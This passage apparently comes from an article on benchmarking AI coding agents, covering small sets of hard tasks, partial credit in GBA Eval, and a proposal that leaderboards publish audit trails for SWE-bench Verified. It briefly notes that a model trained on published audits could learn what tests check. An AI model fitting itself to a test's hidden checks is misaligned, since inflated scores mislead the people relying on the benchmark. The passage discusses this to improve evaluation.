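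Small sets of hard tasks are likely to become more common, since each task takes so much work to write and compute to run. Wang points out that an agent may work for hours on such a task and produce only a single pass or fail. Partial credit and the frame-by-frame comparison in GBA Eval get more information from each attempt, provided that the extra points measure something users care about.

Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that nobody should publish a leaderboard without an audit trail, which would include audit results, the unstated requirements in the tests, checks for leaked answers, and a second score on any cleaner subset. The second score is almost as precise as the first. For a model at 80% on SWE-bench Verified, leaving out the 82 faulty problems raises the standard error from 1.8 points to 2.0. Publishing the unstated requirements is riskier,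 because a model trained on the audit could learn what the tests check. For a private set, an outside auditor could see the tasks and publish only the error rates.
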